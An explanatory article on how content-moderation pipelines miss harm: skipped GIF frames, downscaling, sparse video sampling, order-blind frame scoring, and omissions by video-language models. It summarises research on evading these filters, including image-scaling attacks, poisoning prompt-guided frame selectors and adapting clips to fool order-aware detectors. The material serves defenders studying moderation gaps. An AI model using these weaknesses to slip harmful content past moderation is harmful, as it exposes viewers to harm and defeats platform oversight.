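# Gaps between what a moderation filter inspects and what people see

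## What does a moderation filter inspect, and what does a viewer see?

Content moderation means deciding which posts, pictures and videos a platform will publish, restrict or remove. People cannot do it all by hand. *Filter-And-Refine* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a paper from TikTok, states that hundreds of millions of new videos appear on high-traffic platforms each day and that software already handles most video moderation. This software, usually a machine-learning model with other programs around it, scores each upload on how likely it is to break a rule, and the platform acts on the score.

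The model in a moderation filter rarely works on the same picture a user will see. Other programs first unpack the file, pick parts of it, convert its colours and shrink it, and the model scores the result. The whole chain, from the first limit on file size to the final decision, is the *moderation pipeline*. Everything the pipeline does to a file before scoring is *preprocessing*, and the model that does the scoring is the *classifier*. If preprocessing removes harmful material, a better classifier will not recover it.

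### One file, two paths

In this example, a harmless sticker shows a hot-air balloon drifting across a transparent sky, with a small name painted on its basket. The sticker is an animated PNG with forty frames, each 1,600 pixels wide and 1,200 high. This web format can hold an *alpha channel*, which sets how opaque each pixel is.

When someone uploads the sticker, the pipeline first checks its size. OpenAI's *Moderation* page and Google Cloud's *Supported image formats and dimensions* both give 20 MB as the limit for an image, and Google's service returns an error for anything larger. A decoder then turns the compressed bytes into grids of pixels. After that, the pipeline selects which frames to inspect. Some services take only one. Google's, for example, reads only the first frame of an animated GIF, the older format for stickers like this. Under that rule, the filter would not inspect thirty-nine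 of the forty balloons.

Most classifiers have no input for transparency, so the pipeline flattens the frame by placing it over a plain colour or discarding the alpha channel. It then shrinks the frame to the size the classifier accepts. For the image-recognition networks VGG19 and ResNet, that is 224 by 224 pixels, as Quiring, Müller and Rieck note in *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (2023). Letters that were 20 pixels tall on the basket are now less than four pixels tall, too small to read.

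The classifier scores what is left, and the pipeline compares the score with a threshold. In an example from OpenAI, a still from a war film scores about 0.86 for violence and 0.38 for graphic violence on a scale from 0 to 1, and the service flags only the first category. OpenAI advises developers to treat such scores as signals for their own policy, not as automatic blocks. A pipeline that scores several frames needs a rule for combining the scores. *The Temporal Moderation Gap* (Cao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual rule for generated video, which is to reject the whole clip if any sampled frame scores above the threshold.

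The path to the viewer is shorter. A browser decodes the same bytes, keeps all forty frames and composites each one onto the page, whose colour shows through wherever the picture is transparent. The page may be white for one viewer and near-black for another using dark mode. The browser then scales the result to the screen and plays it. The viewer sees a balloon cross the page and can read the name on the basket.

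A browser and a moderation pipeline can both follow the PNG standard and still pass on different pictures from the same file. *Portable Network Graphics (PNG) Specification (Third Edition)* (Adler, Boutell and colleagues, 2025) guarantees that a decoder can recover the stored pixels exactly, but it does not prescribe a format for the image that the decoder then delivers.

The exact data that the classifier receives after preprocessing is the *effective view*: here, one flattened balloon, 224 pixels square. What a person sees and hears when an app or browser displays the file is the *rendered experience*. A *preprocessing gap* is a difference between the two that can change the moderation decision. Write P for the preprocessing, s for the classifier's score and τ for the threshold, and the pipeline blocks a file x when

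s(P(x)) > τ.

The filter's decision depends on the file only through P(x), so two files with the same effective view get the same verdict, no matter how different they look on a page.

Whether a pipeline has a gap depends on the platform's rules as well as its software, so many differences between what the filter inspects and what a viewer sees are not gaps. The sticker lost its lettering in preprocessing, but the lettering was only a name, so no rule applied to it. If it had been a threat, the same loss would have been a preprocessing gap.

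### Why pipelines reduce their input

Part of the reason is that most models take an input of fixed size, as Quiring and colleagues explain. A 12-megapixel phone photograph has about 240 times as many pixels as a square of 224 by 224 pixels. Newer designs accept more. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), on a family of open models from Google, describes a vision encoder (the part that turns a picture into numbers for a language model) that takes squares of 896 by 896 pixels. Its successor, described in the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), instead resizes each picture to fit a budget of tokens, the units in which a language model takes its input. This is more flexible than a fixed square, but it still shrinks large pictures.

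Inspecting more of an image can also cost more. Sightengine, a commercial moderation service, promises to analyze the full animation in its help page *How do you process GIF images with multiple frames (animated GIFs)?*, but the number of billable operations depends on the number of frames. For a single picture, the formula in OpenAI's guide to image inputs ties the price to size. A picture of 2,048 by 2,048 pixels counts as 4,916 tokens on GPT-6 Astra at original size, 3,000 at the "high" setting and 308 at the "low" setting, which shrinks it to fit a 512-pixel square. An operator who uses a general-purpose model as a moderator can therefore cut the cost of image input about sixteenfold by having it inspect a coarser picture.

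Delay also limits how much a filter can inspect, because a user is often waiting. Singh, Doshi and colleagues (2026), in *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator*, report that their compact NVIDIA model takes 76 milliseconds to answer on a picture with text, against 118 for a rival, Llama Guard 4. The clips that Cao and colleagues tested had 97 frames, so checking every frame in sequence at 76 milliseconds each would take more than seven seconds. Checking only the eight frames that their reconstructed pipeline sampled would take about 0.6 seconds. Processing the frames in parallel would shorten the wait but not reduce the total computation.

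A large platform can also save by not running its strong model on every video. Wang and colleagues put a light first-stage program in front of their strong model. It compares each new video with a bank of known high-risk videos and passes on only those that resemble them. This removed 97.5% of the traffic, and the combined system cost 1.5% as much as running the strong model on everything. The system also increased the volume of automatic enforcement by 41%, though Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the first stage can miss violations. For most videos, moderation therefore depends on what the first-stage program receives.

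Google Cloud recommends shrinking images to about 640 by 480 pixels because larger ones may greatly reduce throughput while adding little accuracy. This advice is probably sound for the average picture. But the same page recommends 1,024 by 768 for reading text and only 640 by 480 for SafeSearch, its check for explicit content, so an operator who follows it runs the safety check on a smaller image than Google recommends for reading text.

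### The kinds of filter

The oldest kind of filter in common use is the image classifier, which returns a score for each category on a fixed list. Video services often apply one frame by frame because, according to Cao and colleagues, this takes little compute and the method carries over from still images unchanged.

Operators increasingly use *vision-language models*, which take images and text as input and answer in text. *ShieldGemma 2* (Zeng, Kurniawan and colleagues, 2025) describes an image moderator built from Gemma 3. Singh and colleagues built their Nemotron model from the same family. It can apply a policy that the operator writes in plain language and give its reasons, but it accepts only one image at a time and does not cover video, audio or multi-page documents. To judge a video with a model of this kind, someone has to split it into pieces first. *AI vs. Human Moderators* (2025),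 a comparison on brand safety (keeping advertisements away from unsuitable videos), used frames, thumbnails, accompanying text and automatic transcripts to come closer to what human moderators work from, though transcripts leave out sounds such as screaming.

A third use is checking what an image or video generator produces. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes one set of checks that screens the request and any uploaded pictures, and another that inspects the finished image before the user sees it. OpenAI tested these checks with prompts designed to draw out forbidden images. For the Sunburst version of the model, 77.0% of the prompts ended in a safe image, the safeguards blocked 21.9%, and 1.09% led to the user being shown an unsafe image. For video, OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) describes checks on frames, audio transcripts and written scene descriptions, which stopped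 95.1% of violent or gory output and 99.7% of output about self-harm in testing. These are good results on hard prompts, but they don't show why the misses happened, and misses can have quite different causes.

### Lost, altered or misjudged

Sometimes the harmful material never reaches the classifier. For example, the classifier may not receive the later frames of a GIF, or the soundtrack of a clip when the operator relies on OpenAI's moderation endpoint, which does not classify audio. Cao and colleagues found that about a third of the harmful clips that got through their pipeline contained an unsafe frame that the sampling had skipped. In the other two thirds, every frame passed and the harm lay in their order, which a classifier does not receive when it takes one frame at a time.

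In other cases the classifier receives the picture, but in an altered form that lacks the part that mattered. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* notes that resizing large or oblong pictures to a fixed square can make text unreadable and small objects disappear. To remedy this, Gemma 3 cuts such pictures into crops, but users can turn cropping off for speed.

A classifier can also misjudge content that reaches it intact. *Hate in Plain Sight* (2025) studies AI-generated illusions, which are scenes whose shapes together form a hateful symbol or message that people notice but models fail to detect. Even careful preprocessing can't guarantee that a model will classify these images correctly.

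OpenAI's moderation endpoint accepts images, but it can check only text for harassment and hate. For an image sent without text, it returns a score of 0 in those categories. The endpoint has not assessed the image for hate, so an operator who reads the 0 as "no hate found" is mistaken.

These problems need different fixes. Skipped frames can be addressed by inspecting more frames, and a blurred caption by using a larger or better-made copy, but an overlooked illusion requires a better model. A rough way to tell them apart is to give the classifier the material as people saw it. If its verdict changes, the fault was in the input it originally received.

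These failures differ from *adversarial examples*, which are pictures with a small disturbance computed to make a particular neural network give the wrong answer. An adversarial example exploits the network's weights, the numbers it learned in training. *Decamouflage* (2020), a paper on detecting manipulated images, distinguishes adversarial examples from attacks on the resizing step by what the attacker needs. Making an adversarial example requires either knowledge of the weights or many rounds of watching the model's output. An attack on the resizing step requires neither, because it takes effect before the model runs. Quiring and colleagues point out that such an attack would succeed even against a network that resisted every adversarial example. Lohn (2020), in *Downscaling Attack and Defense*, had already warned that an image can be completely different at the scale a machine uses, and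 that the default settings of some common systems left them vulnerable to this.

A platform can therefore retrain or replace its classifier and defeat a whole set of adversarial examples without closing any of its preprocessing gaps. Many gaps also occur without an attacker. For example, the filter can lose small objects in ordinary holiday photographs. Plain misjudgement is closest to the adversarial case because the fault is in the model, but a model can miss an illusion even if nobody has computed a perturbation against its weights.

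### When the filter receives more than people see

A filter can also inspect content that viewers never see. Transparent pixels still have colours stored in them, and an artist may leave an old sketch in the balloon's transparent sky. A pipeline that discards the alpha channel makes the sketch visible again. Sightengine's *What image types are supported?* explains that most of the company's models discard the alpha channel on purpose, to find offending content even where high transparency makes it hard to see. Animated PNGs can also contain a hidden picture. As Adler and colleagues define the format, an animated PNG always contains a static image for printers and other devices that cannot play the animation, and this image need not be one of the animation's frames. When it isn't, a pipeline without support for animation would score a picture that nobody with an ordinary browser sees.

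The likely error here is a wrongful block, though whether a platform considers it wrong depends on its goals. Dropping the transparency is a sensible precaution for a service that would rather flag too much than too little. But the artist whose balloon picture is rejected over an invisible sketch will have trouble finding out why.

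## How much of an animation or video does a filter look at?

Google, Microsoft and Alibaba all sell image-moderation services that inspect one frame of an animated GIF by default, and some of these services don't let the customer request more. Video filters usually check a limited number of frames taken at regular intervals. Both are forms of *frame sampling*, which means checking only some frames of an animation or video, so the skipped frames are not part of the effective view.

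### Animated images

In March 2025 a customer asked on Microsoft's support forum whether Azure AI Content Safety, the company's moderation service, checks every frame of a GIF. Six days later the customer, Matt C (2025), reported in *How are animated GIFs handled by the Azure Content Safety API?* that the service appeared in a test to assess only the first frame, and asked Microsoft to improve it. Nobody from Microsoft replied in the thread.

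The company had already documented this. Microsoft's *QuickStart*, a setup guide for developers, gives the first-frame rule in both a 2024 version and the current one. Microsoft applies the same rule when it checks an image together with its text. A note in Microsoft's *Exercise*, a training unit in which developers screen customers' photos for a camping shop, also mentions the rule. Between the two versions of the guide, Microsoft raised the maximum picture size from 2,048 to 7,200 pixels a side but did not change the rule for animations.

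Alibaba Cloud offers more choice, but only in one of its two interfaces. *Image Moderation 2.0 Asynchronous Detection API* describes a service that returns its result later, and Alibaba advises customers to wait at least 30 seconds before requesting it. Customers can set a capture interval and a maximum number of frames. The service checks only the first frame of a GIF unless the customer sets an interval, in which case it checks up to 10 frames by default and up to 100 on request. If these settings would stop short of the end of the animation, the service adjusts the interval to cover more of it. For a GIF of the forty-frame balloon sticker, checking ten frames would probably mean checking every fourth one. Alibaba bills for each frame it checks, so checking all forty would cost four times as much.

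The other interface returns its result immediately. Alibaba Cloud's *Image Moderation V2.0 API* gives the same first-frame rule for GIFs and lists no setting to change it. An operator who wants an immediate verdict on a whole animation has to split it into still pictures first.

Google's *Cloud Vision API . files* describes a partial way around the first-frame limit, a separate method for GIFs and multi-page documents. It extracts at most five frames from each file and lets the customer choose which ones. This would still leave thirty-five frames of the balloon sticker unchecked.

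Sightengine treats an animated GIF as a video and promises to process every frame, although on another help page it promises only "all relevant frames". If a GIF has a very large number of frames, Sightengine may return an error instead of a verdict, and the customer can then split the file or arrange a custom plan.

OpenAI leaves the choice to the developer. Its general-purpose models accept only non-animated GIFs, but a single request can contain up to 1,500 images. A developer using one of these models for moderation can therefore split an animation into frames and send all of them, or send only one and recreate the first-frame problem.

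Much of this documentation covers GIFs and leaves other animated formats unclear. Google and OpenAI both list PNG and WebP as accepted formats without mentioning animation, although both formats support it. An operator who lets users post animated PNGs needs to test what the service does with them. The result matters more for a montage than for a looping sticker, which a single frame may represent well.

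### The arithmetic of sampling a video

*Analyze videos*, from the commercial service Moderation API, describes a typical way to check video. The service takes one frame per second, up to a default maximum of ten, and spaces the frames evenly over the whole video. If the customer turns off the even spacing, the ten frames cover only about the first ten seconds. The service runs its image checks on each frame and flags the video if any frame fails. It charges three units per frame and rejects videos longer than ten minutes.

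How often such a check includes a short harmful segment is a matter of simple arithmetic. Suppose a filter takes one frame every Δ seconds, and a harmful segment of d seconds starts at a random moment. If the segment lasts at least as long as the interval, one of the sampled frames must fall inside it. If the segment is shorter, it contains a sampled frame only when the next one comes within d seconds of its start, which happens a fraction d/Δ of the time. The probability that the filter samples the segment is therefore

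p = min(1, d/Δ).

A filter that checks 16 frames of a two-minute video samples one every 7.5 seconds (120/16), so its chance of sampling a frame from a 3-second segment is 3/7.5, or 40%. To be certain of including the segment, the operator needs an interval of 3 seconds or less, which means at least 40 frames. The table gives this probability for other lengths and numbers of frames.

| Frames checked | 1-minute video | 2-minute video | 10-minute video |
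|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 25% | 5% |
| 16 | 80% | 40% | 8% |
| 40 | 100% | 100% | 20% |

When a filter samples a fixed number of frames, its chance of sampling a short segment is inversely proportional to the length of the video. Moderation API's default of ten frames covers a 30-second clip well, with one frame every three seconds, but at the ten-minute limit the frames are a minute apart. *VideoOdyssey* (2026), which tests how well models answer questions about very long videos, uses videos that average 109 minutes. Sampling 64 frames from a video of that length means one every 102 seconds, which gives about a 3% chance of sampling a 3-second segment. With 256 frames, the interval is 26 seconds and the chance is about 12%.

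The formula gives an upper limit on detection, because the classifier still has to recognise what the frame shows. If it recognises 80% of harmful frames, the filter in the two-minute example catches the segment 32% of the time, not 40%. The filter samples at most one frame from a segment shorter than the interval, so the classifier has no other frame to check if that one is blurred or ambiguous.

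### Omissions by video-language models

A video-language model takes a set of frames together and answers questions about the video in words. In *Failures to Surface Harmful Contents in Video Large Language Models*, Cao, Song and colleagues (2025) tested how often such models leave out harm that people can easily see. (A different team, led by Cao and Guo, did the study of generated video described earlier.) Cao and Song's team added clips of violence, crime or pornography to 200 ordinary videos from a public dataset. The clip briefly filled the screen in one version, played in a corner throughout in another, and covered the whole video as a see-through layer in a third. They chose settings that kept the clip clearly visible to human viewers.

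They then asked five open models whether each video contained the kind of harm in question, and measured how often each model answered no (the omission rate). The omission rate was above 90% in 31 of the 45 combinations of placement, model and kind of harm. For the short full-screen segment, the average rates were 99% for violence, 91% for crime and 100% for pornography. The lowest rate in the experiment was 41%, for one model on pornography in the corner.

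Even these figures overstate how well the models did. When a model answered yes, the researchers sometimes asked it where and when the harm occurred. In the examples they print, the model never gave the right time range. It placed a theft at 59 minutes in a video less than two minutes long, and described a woman in a hospital instead of the theft. A human moderator could not have used that answer to find the scene.

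The researchers name three causes. The first is sparse sampling. Most of these models take 8, 16 or 32 evenly spaced frames, whatever the length of the video. But the skipped frames can't explain most of the failures with the short segment. In a later experiment, the same team counted the harmful frames that evenly spaced sampling delivered (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2025, *Poisoning Prompt-Guided Sampling in Video Large Language Models*). With 32 frames per video, the average was 0.92, so the model usually received one harmful frame, and the omission rate was still about 90%.

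Compression is the second cause. A language model has a limit on the number of tokens it can take, and the frames and the question have to share it. With N frames, P tokens per frame, L tokens of text and a limit of B,

N · P + L ≤ B.

The researchers use a limit of 8,192 tokens as an example. At that limit, a model that spends 196 tokens on each frame (a grid of 14 by 14) can fit at most 41 frames. Many models therefore merge neighbouring tokens. Reducing the grid to 7 by 7 uses 49 tokens per frame and fits up to 167 frames, but each frame keeps only a quarter of its detail, so a small picture in a corner can blend into its surroundings. LLaMA-VID, one of the models in the researchers' survey, reads a frame every second but keeps only two tokens for each.

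The third cause is that the model makes weak use of the visual evidence it does have. The researchers compared one of the five models with its own vision encoder on the same videos, 100 harmless and 100 harmful for each category. The two did about equally well on the harmless videos, but the full model did much worse than the encoder alone on the harmful ones. The encoder had captured the information, but the language model failed to report it.

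*Do Input-Level Defenses Transfer to Observation-Level Attacks on VideoLLMs?* (Zhu, Song and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by a group that includes members of the original team, tested some of this more directly. The researchers started with videos that had already got past five open models. They applied eleven existing clean-up methods to the sampled frames, such as removing noise or rebuilding the picture, and counted how many videos the models then caught. On average, the models caught 4.9% of videos when the harm was in a short segment and 3.0% when it was in every frame. The methods remove the kind of noise that adversarial examples depend on, which these frames didn't contain, and the methods couldn't restore frames that the sampler had skipped.

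Removing the compression step helped more, raising the detection rate from 4.8% to 11.0% in the tests where harm was present in every frame. This is good evidence that compression causes some of the missed detections, but 89% of the videos still got through. The gains were also uneven. One model, VideoLLaMA3, improved by 28 percentage points on pornography but got 4 points worse on violence. Zhu and colleagues suggest that pornography is often recognisable from a single picture, while violence and crime tend to depend on what happens over time.

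The original study was limited to models of up to 32 billion parameters because the researchers had two consumer graphics cards to run them on. It tested five models, using only ten harmful clips for each kind of harm, and the researchers inserted the clips artificially. They tested no proprietary models, though they expected similar weaknesses there because Google had reported using 16 evenly spaced frames with Gemini 1.5 Pro. The results show that a model that describes videos well can be very poor at moderating them, but the study didn't measure the failure rate of any platform's filter.

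### Newer and proprietary models

Newer proprietary models also miss a lot of harmful content, though the 2026 results come from different tests and so can't confirm or refute those omission rates. *Auditing Exposure to Harmful Content on TikTok using Multimodal Language Models* (2026) compares several models with human annotators on a set of 300 TikTok videos. A Gemini model found 52% of the videos that the annotators had judged harmful when it was given selected frames, and 58% when it was given the video itself.

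The six-point gain came with more false alarms. Of the videos Gemini flagged, annotators judged 68% harmful when it was given frames and only 59% when it was given the full video. The two methods scored almost the same on a measure that combines misses and false alarms. Nobody had inserted anything into these videos to get past a filter, so some of the misses probably reflect disagreement over what counts as harmful, which no change in sampling would fix.

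More frames do not reliably help on long videos either. In *VideoOdyssey*, going from 64 to 128 frames lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 51.1% to 50.4%. Of three other models, one improved with more frames and two got worse. *VideoOdyssey* attributes this to sampling that remains sparse on videos this long, and to added frames that may be irrelevant and make the useful ones harder to pick out. The models were answering general questions about a video rather than making moderation decisions, but a moderation model also has to find a few important frames among many.

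In *Distributed Implicit Harm*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested more than thirty models on videos whose parts are harmless on their own but harmful together. Without guidance, Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised 17.9% of the harmful videos whose meaning was spread over several scenes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 20.7% and GPT-5.4 11.2%. When the prompt listed harm categories, these figures rose to 44.3%, 38.3% and 14.5%. Even the strongest models often judged the separate parts correctly but missed their combined meaning. Better sampling alone is unlikely to fix this kind of failure.

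### Denser sampling

For harm that a single frame can show, the most dependable remedy is to check more frames. An operator can decide on the shortest harmful segment that matters under its rules and set the sampling interval to that length, so that the sampler cannot skip such a segment. In their study of generated video, Cao, Guo and colleagues confirm that checking all 97 frames of a clip catches harm that falls between samples, but not harm that depends on the order of the frames.

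The cost rises in proportion to the number of frames checked. On a ten-minute video, Moderation API's default of ten frames costs 30 units, while checking a frame every three seconds would take 200 frames and cost 600 units. An hour of video at the same interval has 1,200 frames to check. Nemotron, NVIDIA's compact moderator, takes 76 milliseconds for a picture with text, so it would need about 90 seconds to check them all.

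Checking more frames also increases false alarms if the service blocks a video whenever any one frame fails. Suppose the classifier wrongly flags one harmless frame in a thousand, and its errors are independent. It would wrongly block 1.6% of harmless videos with 16 frames checked, 3.9% with 40, and 70% with 1,200. The true increase would be smaller, because neighbouring frames look alike and real errors cluster. But an operator who samples much more densely will probably have to raise the threshold or require more than one failed frame, and either change loses some of the added detection.

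With a video-language model, more frames can also mean less detail in each. Newer models can take many more frames, however. Qwen3-VL, an open model from Alibaba, accepts up to 2,048 evenly spaced frames, according to *Poisoning Prompt-Guided Sampling*. On a 109-minute film that would be one frame every 3.2 seconds, close to the interval that guarantees a sample from a 3-second segment. With such models available, many operators now sample sparsely mainly to save money.

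### Random offsets

A fixed schedule takes the same frames from the same file every time. If a harmful segment falls between two of them, the filter will miss it again when the platform repeats the check or another user uploads the same file. The operator can avoid this by starting the schedule at a random point within the first interval. If the segment lasts d seconds and the sampled frames are Δ seconds apart, each check then has a new d/Δ chance of catching the segment, wherever it lies in the video.

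Using random offsets adds almost no work, but it doesn't raise the average coverage of a single check. Extra frames are also better spent on one denser pass than on a repeat check. Two independent passes of 16 frames would sample the 3-second segment in the two-minute video with probability 1 − 0.6², or 64%, compared with 80% for a single pass of 32 evenly spaced frames. Random offsets are therefore most useful where a platform already checks the same material more than once, for example after a user reports it. The case for them rests on this arithmetic. *Poisoning Prompt-Guided Sampling* also recommends randomised sampling but does not test it.

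### Choosing frames by content

A sampler can choose frames by their content instead of spacing them evenly, for example by keeping frames that differ from each other and dropping near-duplicates. ShareGPT4Video, one of the five models in the omission study, selects key frames this way, and it still missed 95% to 100% of the short harmful segments. Cao, Song and colleagues concluded that the small number of frames was the main cause, and that the method of choosing them mattered less.

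Later results from the same group suggest that how frames are chosen can matter a great deal. A different kind of selector compares each frame with the moderator's question and keeps the frames that match it best. In *Poisoning Prompt-Guided Sampling*, the best selector of this type reduced the omission rate for short segments from roughly 90% to 16.7%, using the same 32 frames. Two others averaged about 30% and 42%.

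Some of this improvement may not carry over to practice. The researchers gave the selector a description of the clip it was looking for, which they acknowledge is the most favourable setting. A platform does not know in advance what an upload contains, so it has to ask about every category in its rules. The selector also has to decode and score many candidate frames before it can discard any. For videos of a minute or two, it scored 60 to 130 frames to choose 32. Instead of scoring 130 frames for relevance, an operator might do better to score them for harm.

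A selector that chooses frames by their content can also pick irrelevant ones. *Select, Compress, Reinvest* (2026) examines 93 cases in which a model answered wrongly after a selector had picked eight frames from a long video. The most common problem was that several of the eight frames showed visually striking but irrelevant material, such as title cards, requests to subscribe, dark transitions, or unrelated chapters. The sample was not random and covered only failures, so it can't show how often this happens.

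The more serious weakness is that an uploader can influence a ranking based on the file's content, unlike a fixed schedule. *Poisoning Prompt-Guided Sampling* shows that manipulating the ranking brought average omission rates back to between 84% and 97%. The paper advises operators who use such selectors to log the relevance scores, inspect a random sample of the discarded frames, and run the harm check on a different model from the one that does the ranking. None of these fully solves the problem, but inspecting discarded frames would at least let the operator estimate what the selector misses.

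### Separate image checks

Cao, Song and colleagues also propose sending randomly chosen frames to an image model before the video model runs. Image models usually keep more detail because they don't have to fit dozens of frames into one input. This could help with small pictures in a corner, which a video model's compression degrades most. The researchers did not test the idea and warn that the added computation may make it impractical.

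A second check can find harm only in the frames it receives. In the later paper, the team added a separate harm detector that inspected the frames the selector had already chosen, and the omission rate fell by only 8 points, from about 93%. An image check that draws its own frames, evenly spaced and with a random offset, would not depend on the selector's choices. It can also use a small classifier that needs little compute, so an operator can sample at a much shorter interval than with a large video model and keep the large model for questions that need several frames at once.

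## Would checking every frame be enough?

A filter that checks every frame leaves no gaps between samples, but it can still miss harm that lies in the order of events. A short clip might show a host tipping something from an unlabelled bottle into a glass, a guest drinking from it, and the guest then lying on a sofa with closed eyes. Many people would take this for a drugging. Exactly the same pictures in the opposite order would make a harmless clip, in which the guest dozes on the sofa, then has a drink, and the host tops up the glass.

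A filter that scores each frame separately and keeps the highest score will give both clips the same verdict. It is an *order-blind filter*, meaning that shuffling the frames does not change its score. Cao, Guo and colleagues prove this in their study of generated video, then measure how much harm gets through as a result.

### Why the verdict stays the same

Suppose the classifier scores the three frames 0.20, 0.10 and 0.30, and the filter blocks any clip with a frame that scores above 0.45, the threshold in the study. The highest score is 0.30, so the clip passes. The reversed clip has the same scores in the opposite order, so it passes too.

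The same is true of any clip, however someone reorders it:

1. The classifier scores each frame on its own, so a frame gets the same score wherever it stands in the clip.
2. Shuffling adds no frames and removes none, so the clip and its shuffled copy have the same collection of scores.
3. The highest number in a collection does not depend on the order of the numbers.
4. The clip and its copy therefore have the same highest score, and the filter blocks both or neither.

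In symbols, if s(f) is the score of a frame f, a clip V with frames f₁ to f_T gets the score

b(V) = max(s(f₁), s(f₂), …, s(f_T)),

and b(V′) = b(V) for every shuffled copy V′.

A filter that lets the harmless copy through must therefore let the harmful clip through too. Lowering the threshold to 0.25 would block both the drugging and the nap. Averaging the scores has the same weakness, because the average is 0.20 in either order. A more accurate classifier won't help if each frame is harmless on its own, because low scores are then correct.

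The proof doesn't cover a filter that samples frames by position, since a shuffle moves different frames into the sampled positions. A filter that checked only the first frame would score the drugging 0.20 and the reversed clip 0.30. But this difference comes only from which frame is first, so it doesn't help the filter recognise the drugging.

Some filters that take in a whole video at once are order-blind too. A model that turns each frame into a list of numbers and averages the lists before scoring loses the order. Other models keep some information about position, so the researchers tested one, X-CLIP, which scores how well a video matches a written description. They took 168 real clips of people in action and shuffled the frames of each one eight times. The average match score was 0.2429 in the right order and 0.2430 after shuffling, so X-CLIP was order-blind in practice on these clips.

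### How much got through

The main experiment used 123 requests from T2VSafetyBench, a public set of test requests for text-to-video generators. In 52 of them, labeled "sequential action" in the benchmark, the harm emerges from a series of steps that each look innocent. In the other 71, it depends on a link in meaning between elements that are innocent on their own.

An open generator, LTX-Video, made four clips per request, each from a different random starting point. The filter scored 8 of the 97 frames in each clip with Q16, an open classifier for inappropriate images. A vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL, then judged whether the clip was harmful, given the same eight frames together and in order.

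For 32.7% of the sequential-action requests (17 of 52), at least one of the four clips was harmful and passed the filter. Of the individual clips, 12.5% were harmful and passed. These requests used the benchmark's original wording, and rewriting them made no significant difference. The other 71 requests produced no such clips in their original wording, so the problem was concentrated in actions that unfold in steps. It also occurred with four generators other than LTX-Video, at rates between 29% and 46% on the sequential-action requests.

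To find out how much denser checking would help, the researchers scored all 97 frames of each of the 107 harmful clips that had passed the filter, from both original and rewritten requests. This caught 35 clips and missed 72, and it required checking twelve times as many frames.

Replacing Q16 with a stronger model helped even less. The researchers took 29 clips that had passed the full check and showed Qwen2.5-VL their frames one at a time. It flagged 7 of the clips, although it had judged all 29 harmful when it received eight frames in order. This is good evidence that the classifier missed harmful clips mainly because it didn't see the frames in sequence, and less because it was poor at recognising pictures.

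The exact rates are much less certain than the pattern. The researchers reconstructed the filter from open-source parts and tested no live service. They also set its threshold to wrongly block 5% of a sample of only 30 harmless clips. When they redrew this sample at random, the threshold ranged from 0.28 to 0.88. A harmful clip passed the filter on 27% of sequential-action requests at the strictest of these thresholds and 62% at the loosest.

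### The shuffle test with human viewers

The proof matters in practice only if people find the ordered clip harmful and its shuffled copy harmless. The researchers tested this with 110 participants, using 61 of the clips that had passed the filter and 64 harmless control clips. Each participant saw the material in one of five forms and rated how strongly each item showed the harm, from 0 to 100. A rating above 50 counted as a vote to block.

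| Form | Votes to block harmful clips | Votes to block controls |
|---|---|---|
| Video in order | 70.6% | 5.0% |
| Eight stills in order | 59.8% | 4.6% |
| Shuffled video | 16.0% | 4.6% |
| Reversed video | 12.9% | 5.0% |
| Single frame | 9.8% | 4.6% |

Participants voted to block fewer clips after shuffling, which turns smooth movement into a flicker. The reversed videos largely rule out the explanation that participants just couldn't make out what was happening. Playing a clip backwards keeps the movement smooth and changes only its direction, yet votes to block fell even further.

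Participants recognised most of the harm from eight stills shown in the right order, so a filter may not need smooth motion or all 97 frames, but it does need to judge its frames together and in sequence.

Participants voted to block single frames from the clips that had passed the full check 5.4% of the time, about as often as frames from the controls. However, the question described the harm in the same words as the instructions to Qwen2.5-VL, which defined sequential action as an unsafe action that emerges only from the sequence of frames. That wording may have led participants to look for a sequence and give single frames low ratings. Also, all of the harmful clips came from rewritten requests, because the researchers had not saved any from the original ones.

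The study also provides a check on Qwen2.5-VL's judgements. When the model called an ordered clip harmful, a majority of participants agreed 87% of the time. Correcting for this lowers the main rate from 32.7% to 28.5%, which doesn't change the conclusion. The model was much worse on shuffled clips. It still called 54% of them harmful, while a majority of participants called 11% harmful, so it is less sensitive to order than people are.

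### Filters that use the order

Cao, Guo and colleagues also tried Qwen2.5-VL as an order-aware detector. They measured how well it separated the harmful clips from shuffled copies of the same clips using AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen harmful clip scores higher than a randomly chosen shuffled one. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.50. Qwen2.5-VL reached 0.74 and the participants' ratings reached 0.84. Checking frames separately gave 0.50, which follows from the proof.

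This result is promising, but it is some way from a usable filter. The evaluation is partly circular, because the model under test had also decided which clips counted as harmful. The model also had to tell each clip from its own shuffled copy, and hardly anyone uploads shuffled videos. A platform has to pick out harmful clips without blocking too many ordinary ones, and the researchers set no limit on false alarms for that task. The model called none of the 64 controls harmful, but with so few controls the true false-alarm rate could still be almost 5%. At that rate, a service with a million harmless clips a day would wrongly block nearly 50,000 of them.

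An uploader can also adapt to an order-aware detector. When the researchers tested this, the detector's AUC fell to 0.52, close to guessing, but the harm in the adapted clips became easier to find in individual frames. Using both checks held the success rate of such attempts to about 30%, so an operator who adds an order-aware check should keep the frame check.

### Video that people watch as it is generated

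A platform that moderates uploads can wait for its filter to finish before it publishes anything, but a service that streams video as it is generated cannot. *Towards Instant Video Generation* (gen-ai.news, 2026) explains that standard generators work on all the frames of a clip at once, so they have nothing to show until the whole clip is ready. Newer ones produce the frames in order, so a service can stream the beginning while the rest is still being made. A filter that waits for the finished clip would then return its result after the viewer has watched it.

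For this setting, Cao, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Budgeted Safety Verification for Streaming Video Generation*, measure a safeguard by *exposure*, the number of harmful frames a viewer has seen before the safeguard acts. A streaming generator releases its frames in groups, or chunks. If chunk t contains h_t harmful frames, the harm begins in chunk a, and the safeguard withholds chunk k and everything after it, the exposure is

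E = h_a + h_(a+1) + … + h_(k−1).

The generator in the study, Self-Forcing, releases 81 frames in seven chunks, at 16 frames per second. The first chunk has 9 frames and the others have 12. If every frame from the third chunk on is harmful and the safeguard withholds the fifth chunk, the viewer has already seen two harmful chunks, an exposure of 24 frames, or a second and a half. If the safeguard withholds the third chunk, the exposure is zero.

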